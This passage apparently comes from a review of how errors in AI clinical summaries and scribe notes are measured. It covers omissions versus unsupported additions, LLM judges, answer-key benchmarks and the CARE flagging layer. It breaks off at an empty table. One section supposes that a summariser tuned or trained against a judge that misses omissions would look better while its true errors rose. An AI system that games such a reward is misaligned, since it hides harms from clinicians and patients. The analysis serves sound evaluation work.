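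*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a hospital in Groningen. In each pair, a physician wrote one summary and an Epic tool running GPT-4o wrote the other. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated them on five-point scales. The AI summaries had a lower median score for completeness (4.5 against 5.0), a higher one for conciseness (5.0 against 4.5) and the same score for correctness (5.0). Both had a median total of 14 out of 15, so a reader comparing only the totals would miss that the AI summaries left out more.

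The raters noted no hallucinations, but they did not score hallucinations separately and could not see the full records. They could have accepted an invented drug as correct if it suited the patient's condition and the physician's version did not contradict it. The study is therefore much better evidence about omissions than about unsupported additions.

The AI summaries were also short for every patient, at 68 to 176 words, while the physicians' ranged from 40 to 966. Their short length may have been a particular problem for long stays. Twenty AI summaries scored 2 or lower for completeness, and ten of these lacked the clinical course, but Mehri and colleagues do not report whether they came from the longer stays. Both reviewers said they would trust 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'.

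In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), the AI summaries were rated more complete than the clinicians' summaries but contained more invented content. Residents had ten minutes to review each record and three minutes to edit a draft, so the result may not hold when clinicians have more time.

The way errors are labelled can also change the apparent balance between omissions and unsupported additions. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports on 100 summaries from the Stanford pilot that received detailed feedback. Physicians found missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and made-up content in 2%. Omissions look about 12 times as common as additions if only made-up content counts as an addition. If factual mistakes count too, up to 22%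 of the summaries had an addition, close to the 25% that had an omission.

Some of the omissions in the Stanford study were details that the summary mentioned but did not emphasise enough, according to a passage from the study quoted by TechTarget. Such details would count as present in a calculation of recall.

Automated checking can produce much higher counts. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about another Epic tool, IP Insights, in Mount Sinai's seven-hospital system. The researchers' software split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. That is about seven per summary, roughly 200 times as many as the San Diego physicians reported. The tools differed, but the difference in counting methods probably explains part of such a large gap.

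In a small test of 295 claims from five summaries, the software agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the claims and disagreed on nine. At its overall flagging rate, it would have flagged about 35 of these claims. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, about a quarter of those flags would be wrong.

Yesil Science also emphasises that the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. This makes omissions likely, but Yesil Science gives no omission rate. The rate can't be inferred from the 5.8% figure, because hospital notes repeat information and most of their content does not belong in a summary.

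### The same notes under four review standards

Fox and colleagues measured how much an error count depends on the reviewer. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were mock consultations from UK primary care, 45 came from ACI-Bench, and the researchers wrote the other 40. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

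Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to review. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it for any defensible reason. GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed.

This panel upheld 618 errors, which appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). After allowing for repeats, the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. In one note, a prescription for up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets became 500 mg, half the intended maximum dose. In another, Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In a third, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note recorded it as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug.

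A scribe connected to a patient record might avoid inventing names and would have the consultation date. Without the errors about identity and dates, 24.8% of notes had an error.

The researchers then had Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, again under a more lenient instruction. Opus 5 was to uphold any error, even a minor or arguable one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

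| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Opus 5 upheld more than eight times as many errors when the instruction was changed. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Opus 5. A supplier could therefore report an error in 28%, 55% or 97% of the same notes, depending on the model and instruction it used.

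The standard can also affect how the products rank. Under the strict instruction, the panel upheld errors at a rate 4.5 times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the gap shrank to 1.2 times and the two worst products swapped places. Fox and colleagues advise against ranking the products, partly because two worked from audio and the third from a transcript.

Clinicians seem to be closer to the lenient standard. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 errors that the panel had upheld, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. The samples also included, mixed in with these, 13 possible errors that the panel had considered important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. This could mean that the panel was too strict, or that clinicians tend to accept an error once someone has pointed it out. The samples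 were too small and one-sided to tell which.

Error counts may therefore depend a good deal on whether clinicians have to find the errors themselves. In a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, Bergman and colleagues measured the error burden of the vendor's AI notes at 24.4% with an automated reviewer and 6.2% with clinicians working unaided.

### Why the share of omissions varies so much

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues' panel upheld, compared with between 54% and 86% in three earlier audits. The panel treated omissions and unsupported additions very differently, so the lower share does not show that scribes have largely stopped leaving things out.

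The panel upheld 32.2% of possible errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of possible fabrications, but only 6.1% of the possible omissions from the search for missing facts. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript. To confirm an omission, the reviewer must also judge that the fact belonged in the note, which makes omissions easy to reject for a reviewer told to reject doubtful cases. If the panel had upheld those omissions as often as fabrications, they would have made up about 44% of all errors.

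GPT-5.5, one of the panel's reviewers, later examined 40 of the rejected omissions. The panel had rejected 26 of them because the fact was immaterial or the note did not need it, and another ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. It is reasonable not to count a fact as omitted if it appears elsewhere, but a reader who looks for allergies beside a prescription may miss one that the scribe recorded in the social history. Some other audits would count that allergy as missing from the section where it belonged.

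The earlier audits relied on people to find the errors. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripts of 11 real outpatient visits aloud to two commercial scribes while a researcher played the patient. They then looked for errors in the 22 draft notes from each product.

| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
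| Omission | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

The two products had similar error totals but seem to have different operating points. Product B had fewer omissions and more of every other type of error. If both products were equally prone to each type, splits as uneven as those for omissions and for irrelevant text would each occur by chance about 2% to 3% of the time. Product B had 13 additions and wrong outputs combined, compared with 7 for the other product, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

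The clearest pattern is that product B covered more but also included more that the reader did not want, so it had higher recall and probably lower relevance precision. It is uncertain whether it also produced more invented content. These calculations treat the errors as independent, although several could come from one difficult script.

In the other two audits in the comparison, omissions made up 76.3% of errors for five scribes in simulated visits (Anderson and colleagues) and 86.3% for ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts (Kernberg and colleagues). Some audits do not count omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* records only whether each of six products made at least one. All six did, so the result does not show which products omit less.

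An error type's share of all errors is also a poor guide to how often it occurs. Product B made 1.5 omissions per note, which were 54% of its errors. If its developer removed every other kind of error, omissions would make up 100% of its errors but still occur 1.5 times per note.

The reverse happened with a scribe that could use a camera as well as a microphone. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that 36 of the scribe's 46 errors were wrong or added information. Errors of any kind were rare, with 46 across 2,160 items of medication history, an accuracy of 98%. Seeing the medicine packets had removed almost all of the omissions that occurred with sound alone.

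Some of the results are closer together when the studies are compared by the share of notes with an error instead of the number of errors. In a real-world pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found an accidental omission in 18%. The figure in the three-scribe audit was 15.4%. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the pilot relied on physicians checking their own notes and the audit used two sceptical models.

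### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

Even equally strict reviewers can disagree about what counts as support for a claim. Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, argues in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that many reported hallucinations are legitimate medical reasoning. Its researchers generated notes from 100 consultation transcripts and had an LLM judge check them. The judge marked an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinations when it accepted only claims stated explicitly in the transcript, but 9.1% when it also accepted reasonable inferences. The lower figure was close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

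The second judge could also look up medical terms and drug names, and it compared each claim with facts from the whole consultation instead of one section. The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% therefore reflects several changes, some of them uncontroversial. For example, the first judge had marked "lisinopril" as a hallucination because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril, and almost any clinician would consider that an error by the judge.

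Diagnoses are harder to judge. In the published example, a patient who takes ibuprofen every day has burning stomach pain. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The diagnosis in the note is "peptic ulcer disease". Augnito argues that an assessment without a diagnosis would be incomplete, and that penalising the inference would teach models to leave out useful reasoning. This is fair, but "possible peptic ulcer disease" would have been closer to what the doctor knew while waiting for the test.

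The plan gives the strongest reason for disagreement. The second judge also accepted a recommendation to consider referring the patient to a specialist if the symptoms persisted, because guidelines support it, even though the doctor had not mentioned a referral. Williams and colleagues would count this as a hallucination, as they did the invented rheumatology and neurology appointments. A later reader would probably assume that the doctor had considered a referral and perhaps discussed it with the patient.

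A diagnosis can be inferred from the facts of a case, but whether a conversation or an examination took place cannot. It therefore makes sense to accept an equivalent term, such as lisinopril for Zestril, to label an inferred diagnosis as a suggestion for the clinician to confirm, and to require direct evidence for any action, finding or advice recorded in the note. Under this rule, the phrase "alert, in no acute distress" would also need evidence. Augnito's second judge accepted it as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, although nobody in the transcript said it. Accepting such phrases can lead to invented examinations, like those in the notes of telephone calls.

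Inferences can also hide ordinary mistakes. In Augnito's example, the note records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. Pack-years are years of smoking multiplied by packs smoked per day, so the figure is correct only if he smoked one pack a day.

The similar averages for the second judge and the human annotators do not show that they rejected the same claims. Two reviewers can each reject about 10% of claims but choose different ones, and *Beyond Literal Summarization* does not report how often they agreed on individual claims. Additions can also affect how a scribe is regulated. According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state.

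### Rules for comparing error counts

Published error counts are most useful to a hospital when it can tell how researchers produced them. A few rules prevent the most common mistakes in reading them.

- Compare systems on the same records. In the three-scribe audit, 43.4% of the notes from the UK mock consultations had an error, compared with 13.5% of those from ten consultations that one of the researchers wrote. The same products wrote both sets of notes, and the same panel reviewed them.
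- Look for counts of both omissions and unsupported additions, and check whether wrong values count as additions. A study whose reviewers could not see the source cannot give a reliable count of either.
- Do not compare rates with different denominators. Asgari and colleagues' hallucination rate of 1.47% is per sentence, while Williams and colleagues' rate of 42% is per summary.
- Find out which errors were serious enough to count. One vendor's published score of 90.2% for capturing information treated a missing fact as a defect only if it was major or critical, according to Fox and colleagues.
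- Consider the length of the summaries, and look at errors per claim as well as errors per summary.
- Use one review standard for everything in the comparison, including notes written by clinicians. A vendor's study by Palm and colleagues reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes, but also in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The second figure makes the first much easier to interpret.

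A fair comparison also needs enough notes. Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 notes again and found an error rate of 27.8% (95% interval 20.5% to 36.6%). They conclude that a sample of this size could not distinguish two products whose true error rates were ten percentage points apart.

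## Why automated checkers find additions more easily than omissions

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so developers often give the work to an LLM judge. If a summary lists an aspirin allergy, the judge can search the source record for it. An omission leaves no sentence to search for, so the judge has to work out what the summary should have contained, decide whether it matters, and confirm that it appears nowhere in the summary.

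Researchers have also paid much less attention to omissions. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter searched the papers from a large conference on language technology in 2025 and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". A search of another conference gave 64 hits for "hallucination" and one for "omission". Reiter suggests that this is partly because omissions are harder to detect.

### Looking up a claim in the record

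*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for unsupported additions in brief hospital courses. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the summary into short claims and the patient's notes into short facts. For each claim, a search returns up to 50 of the most relevant facts. The model then labels the claim as supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed. In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The search returned nursing notes that gave a procedure as the reason, so the model labelled the claim as not supported.

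On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' consensus for up to 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of short claims. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of short claims. VeriFact therefore seems to do about as well as one clinician, though matching a consensus is easier than matching another clinician.

High agreement was also easier to reach because most of the claims were supported. The clinicians agreed on only 34% of the short claims that at least one of them had labelled as not supported. So checking additions, though easier than checking omissions, still involves difficult judgements.

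Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact cannot find omissions. Running it in reverse, to check whether each fact in the record appears in the summary, would list every fact the summary left out, but most of those facts would not have belonged in the summary.

### Gaps are hard for models to find

Models can struggle to find missing text even when they don't have to judge its importance. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A simple program could do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of only 71.2%.

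Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code, and their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they looked for missing lines. The inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in a poem or a piece of code, which may explain part of the gap.

Fu and colleagues suggest the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model gives weight to different parts of its input. A deleted line has no position in the input that could receive weight. When they put a marker at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits their explanation, but the markers also show where to look and how many lines are missing, which would help any reader. A clinical checker can't use such markers, because placing them would require knowing where the omissions are.

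The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is a problem for checking good summaries, which have few omissions.

### Building notes with a known omission

Testing LLM judges of clinical notes requires notes that are certain to lack a particular fact. The team that audited the three commercial scribes describes how it made such notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The team could not use clinicians' reference notes as the answer key because they had too many material discrepancies with the transcripts, an average of 10.7 per note in the 53 from PriMock and 7.1 in the 45 from ACI-Bench.

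Missing facts accounted for 310 of the 566 material discrepancies in the PriMock notes. This is partly because the notes are brief by design, and a single model audited them under a strict standard. Other discrepancies are harder to excuse, such as a reference note that gave a definite diagnosis when the doctor had said "i think you've got a little contusion". A judge using that note as its standard could penalise a summary for correctly preserving the doctor's uncertainty.

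The researchers built their own answer key in four steps:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Three further model checks looked for unsupported facts, poor judgements of importance and information from outside the transcript.
2. A model corrected the reference note to agree with the transcript and the list, which produced an "intact" note.
3. The researchers' software made a second version of the note with one error, by removing a fact, adding a claim or altering one.
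4. Other models checked the edit, and the researchers discarded pairs that failed.

To test the first step, they used consultations whose human authors had already listed the facts. The model recovered 646 of 650.

The result was 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The main tests used 495 of them, including 293 omissions. Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. About 32% of the facts in the intact notes appeared more than once, and 55 of 126 attempts at complete removal failed the final check. The 293 omissions therefore include 150 complete removals, 86 pairs in which a fragment of the fact remains and 57 in which the fact still appears elsewhere in the note.

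### What the eight judge designs missed

The researchers tested every combination of three choices. The judge checked either support alone or both support and completeness, it gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it ran either once or eight times with the answers combined.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the intact one, with ties counting as half. A judge that cannot tell the notes apart scores 0.5. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note when given only that note, as it would be in practice.

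| What the judge checks | Answer | Runs | Discrimination, added or altered | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
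| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. The instructions for the first four designs did not mention omissions, so their results are unsurprising. The last four are stronger evidence that omissions are harder to detect, because their instructions asked about missing information and they still did only slightly better than chance. The best design gave the incomplete note a lower score in 43% of pairs, the same score in 41% and a higher score in 16%.

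The main results come from one family of GPT models, which had to answer without reasoning first. When a Gemini model ran two of the designs, discrimination was 0.951 and 0.961 for added or altered content and 0.551 and 0.683 for omissions. The better of the two designs flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and less than 4% of intact notes. A different model can therefore find more omissions, but the Gemini model still detected added or altered content better than omissions.

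People may not have the same gap. The benchmark paper cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both the planted omissions and the planted errors. Their task was different, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Why rewording, voting and optimisation did little

Asking a yes/no judge about completeness as well as support raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, but also raised the share of intact notes it flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. Most of the change came from a greater tendency to flag any note.

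The same thing happened on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts in which physicians have labelled wrong statements but no omissions. Adding completeness to the judge's instructions still made it flag more of the flawed texts (96.8%, up from 87.8%) and more of the correct ones (72.9%, up from 52.8%). Its ability to tell flawed texts from correct ones barely changed.

Running a judge eight times raised discrimination on omissions by an average of only 0.036. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't supply evidence that the judge missed in every run.

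The authors work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the prompt for the judge in its own product included a line saying that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help, but adding an explicit instruction to report omissions helped a little, increasing detection from 16.4% with the original prompt to 25.6%. The share of intact notes flagged stayed at 12.1%, which is still above the 10% the researchers considered usable.

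They also tried GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a model rewrite it to address the mistakes, and keeps the versions that score better. The most promising rewrite raised discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but lowered discrimination by 2.3 points on 47 new ones. The 5.2-point gain was small enough to be due to chance.

An important limitation of these searches was that the judge had to answer without reasoning. An earlier GEPA run had produced a prompt with instructions to list the facts in the transcript and check each one, but the judge had little room to follow them.

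### Listing the facts and checking each one

Two methods did better by turning one open question, whether anything is missing, into many specific ones. The first is a pipeline:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per note in one test.
2. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
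3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent, and looks again at any it considers absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

To detect a missing clindamycin allergy, the judge can now search the note for a phrase, just as VeriFact searches the record for a claim.

The final rule matters because averaging would hide most omissions. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share present by only 2.6 percentage points, and intact notes averaged 95.3%. On the 47 consultations set aside for testing, the rule caught 20.6% of notes with an omission while flagging 2.1% of intact notes. A threshold on the average share caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

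The second method uses the earlier GEPA prompt in a single call, this time with room for the model to reason. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. These are the results on the full test set:

| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
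| Discrimination, added or altered | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost of one run | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission like those in the benchmark. The pipeline would flag about 49 of these notes and 21 intact ones, while the single call would flag about 74 of them and 50 intact ones. The single call would thus find 25 more omissions but raise 29 more false alarms, and both methods would miss more than half of the omissions. The single call's price advantage is also smaller than it looks, because its detection figure uses the majority result of three runs, which would presumably cost three times as much as one.

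Most of the pipeline's improvement seems to come from making the judge answer about every fact. In a control experiment on the test consultations, a plain judge had a discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786.

The evidence that the listing instruction helps the single call is weaker. A plain prompt with the same room to reason scored 0.670, and the GEPA prompt scored 0.669. The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt could also support a useful rule for flagging notes.

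The pipeline may have an unfair advantage because its method for finding omissions is much the same as the one the researchers used to build the answer key, and the same model extracts the facts in both. Two results make this less worrying. A simpler fact-checking method with different prompts did about as well on discrimination. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which system gave which answer, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But the physician was one of the authors, and no outside clinician has labelled the benchmark's omissions.

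The advantage also shrinks on real notes. On 261 notes from the scribe audit, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Real notes leave out more facts than the benchmark's corrected notes, and some of the apparent false alarms are probably omissions that the audit's strict panel rejected. With a new threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for the best plain judge, so its main improvement over that judge was fewer false alarms.

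Checking for omissions does not always require a large model. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to represent the source and summary as numbers, then use anomaly detection to find possible omissions. They report satisfactory results on French medical summaries. This method could make screening cheaper, though a clinician would still need to decide whether the missing content mattered.

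### When the missing fact appears elsewhere

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but appears elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single call flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

In one example, the researchers removed an important finding from the examination section. The examination then read as normal, but the clinician's impression still referred to the finding. A judge that searches the whole note for the finding will see it in the impression and mark it as present.

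By the definition used here, this is a misplaced fact, not an omission. Excluding these 57 notes raises detection to 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the single call. In 55 of the 61 such pairs across the whole benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so someone reading only one section could still miss the fact. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

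### Deciding how much a missing fact matters

The pipeline's rule depends on which facts it classifies as critical, and models do not agree well on this without guidance. Two models graded the importance of 171 details from consultations and agreed on 66%, with a kappa of only 0.177. Kappa is low because both models used the same few grades so often that chance alone would produce about 59% agreement.

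The researchers then wrote a rubric. A fact is critical if leaving it out could change what a clinician does or remove a protection, such as a warning about when to seek help. It is supporting if leaving it out would make the record materially weaker, and peripheral otherwise. With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. The models and details also differed from those in the original comparison, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. In a comparison closer to the original, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56.

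Consistent grades can still be too severe. The physician author graded ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical and at first agreed with only one grade. After considering more context, the physician agreed with six. All ten facts were clinically important to some degree, so the disagreement was about how urgently a missing fact needs attention.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) measures a fact's importance by its effect on diagnosis. It covers the part of the note that records the patient's symptoms and history. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation, finds those missing from the note and separately suggests up to ten possible diagnoses. It then grades each missing fact as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).

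A fact can also receive points for being unusual evidence. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or oppose each diagnosis by the underlying process they suggest. A fact in a group of n facts receives 1/n. Fever, headache and chills might all suggest inflammation, so each would receive 1/3. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only evidence for a *Listeria* infection, it receives 1 even if the infection is unlikely. The score for the note is

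Score = sum over missing facts of max(importance, uniqueness in each group)

One note about a woman with fatigue left out her low haemoglobin (1 point), slightly reduced heart function (0.5), a trip to Vermont (0.1), two cheeseburgers (0.1) and the absence of breathing problems (0.1). The low haemoglobin, which could explain her fatigue, accounts for more than half of the 1.8-point total. The trip would matter much more if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

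Three doctors agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing, and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The second figure may be too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance grade before giving their own. They did not see its answer on whether the fact was missing.

The weights also made little difference when Schumacher and colleagues compared eight summarisers. The average weight of a missing fact was between 0.62 and 0.66 for every model, so ranking the models by weighted score gave the same order as counting omissions. The weights are more useful for deciding which omissions in a particular note to look at first.

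A fact can also matter for reasons other than diagnosis. A penicillin allergy may not change the likely cause of a cough but may greatly change its treatment. The rubric's questions about action and safety would catch the allergy's importance, while a score based on diagnosis could miss it.

### Tuning a summariser against an uneven judge

An LLM judge can also detect an omission but label it as the wrong kind of error. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a test by the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, and Philips, whose software drafts the summary section of radiology reports. An LLM judge scored these summaries for accuracy, clarity, completeness and groundedness (whether the radiology report supports the summary). Two radiologists then said whether they agreed with each score.

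| Measure | Radiologists' agreement with the judge |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 117 of 140 (84%) |
| Groundedness | 109 of 140 (78%) |
| Accuracy | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Completeness | 91 of 140 (65%) |

The judge tended to count omissions as a failure of groundedness, while the radiologists counted them under completeness. This could mislead a developer, who might take a low groundedness score as a sign that the software is inventing things and make it state less. If the real problem was omissions, stating less would make it worse. The judge also gave higher scores to summaries with recommendations, even inappropriate ones, so tuning for its scores could also encourage unsupported additions.

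If a judge finds mainly additions, omissions can increase without anyone noticing. Suppose a judge finds half of the additions and one in twelve omissions, roughly the detection rates of the best of the eight designs on MEDEC and on the benchmark. The first version of a summariser makes 40 additions and 20 omissions in 100 notes, and the judge finds about 22 of these errors. A more cautious version makes 10 additions and 80 omissions, and the judge finds about 12. The number of detected errors would fall by almost half, although the true number had risen from 60 to 90. The same could happen in training if the judge's score is the reward.

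Precision figures also don't measure omissions. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), TORTUS's scribe had a precision of 0.989 in real use. A scribe could leave out more of each consultation and still have the same precision. Participants in the programme preferred a measure that combines the frequency and severity of errors. That measure would be more informative if it counted omissions separately.

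Replacing the judge with one that checks only coverage would make additions harder to detect instead. The pipeline's discrimination on added or altered content was just 0.661, because the listed facts can all still be present when a statement has been invented. A developer therefore needs a separate check that the record supports what the summary says. Before relying on either check, the developer can test it on clinician-reviewed notes, after deleting an important fact from some and adding a false one to others. The test should count how many of each change the check finds and how many unchanged notes it flags.

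## Flagging both kinds of error for a clinician to review

Prompts and training set the balance between omissions and unsupported additions before a clinician sees the draft. A hospital can instead leave the draft unchanged, mark the sentences that the record may not support, and list the sentences from the record whose content may be missing from the draft. The clinician then decides what to delete and what to add.

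Flagging errors for review still involves a trade-off. A detector that finds more errors usually raises more false alarms, which the clinician must spend time reading. False alarms about omissions take up much more of that time, because a long record contains hundreds of sentences that might belong in the summary.

### How CARE produces its flags

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checking layer that works with any summariser. It has three steps.

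1. A strong model, GPT-5, labels a set of past documents. It decides whether the source supports each summary sentence. For each source sentence, it decides whether a good summary would include it, using a human-written reference summary as a guide, and whether the generated summary covers it. An important sentence that the summary does not cover is an omission.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, judges the same sentences without seeing the reference. It answers each question five times on a three-level scale worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and CARE averages the answers. Each summary sentence gets a support score, and each source sentence gets an importance score and a coverage score.
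3. CARE compares the scores with the labels and chooses its thresholds. On new documents, only the cheaper model runs.

CARE flags a summary sentence if its support score is at or below a threshold λ. It lists a source sentence for review if its importance score is at least τ and 1 minus its coverage score is at least γ.

In one ACI-Bench consultation, a man with heart failure had become breathless while playing tennis. CARE flagged 6 of the 33 summary sentences, and GPT-5 had labelled two of these as unsupported, including one about a nurse coming in to review the patient's medication. CARE also flagged 6 of the 38 turns in the conversation. Two were omissions, such as the doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems after cataract surgery. The summary did cover another flagged turn, the patient's account of the tennis match, but the judge had been unsure about it. The clinician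 would read 12 items to find four errors.

### Two guarantees with different meanings

CARE sets λ by conformal risk control. This method uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new example below a chosen limit, α. A document's loss is 1 if at least one unsupported sentence escapes flagging, and 0 otherwise. With n labelled documents, CARE takes the lowest λ for which

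(documents with a missed addition + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 treats the new document as if it had a miss. With 350 documents and α at 0.15, up to 51 may have one. The guarantee is

E[L(λ)] ≤ α

In words, the probability that a new document contains an unflagged unsupported sentence is at most 15%.

For omissions, the loss is the fraction of a document's omissions that CARE fails to surface. If it surfaces nine out of ten, the loss is 0.1. Let R(τ, γ) be the average loss over all documents of the same kind. The guarantee is

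Pr(R(τ, γ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ at 0.05. CARE can therefore be 95% confident that its thresholds leave, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions off the list. This is a much weaker promise about any one document, since a long one can meet the target and still have several omissions that nobody sees.

To find τ and γ, CARE tests 441 pairs of values in an order fixed beforehand, starting with those that surface the most text. It stops at the first pair for which it cannot rule out a risk above α, then uses the passing pair that gives the shortest list. Fixing the order prevents CARE from picking a pair that passed by luck. At these settings, the test needs at least 19 labelled documents, and with fewer, CARE surfaces the whole source.

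CARE has to calibrate importance and coverage together because a sentence must pass both thresholds. Suppose a document has 20 omissions and the importance threshold alone flags 17, a loss of 15%. A coverage threshold shortens the list by dropping sentences that the summary seems to include. If the judge wrongly marks four of the 17 as included, only 13 remain and the loss rises to 35%. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the average loss ranged from 18.8% to 49.8% and exceeded the target on all five datasets.

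Leaving coverage out preserves the guarantee, but the clinician then has to read important sentences that are already in the summary. On ACI-Bench, this increased the share of the source to be read from 29.3% to 57.3%.

### The workload on five tasks

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, with both risk targets set at 15%. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets.

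| Task | Source sentences | Summary sentences flagged | Source sentences surfaced | Omissions surfaced | Documents with an omission left off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
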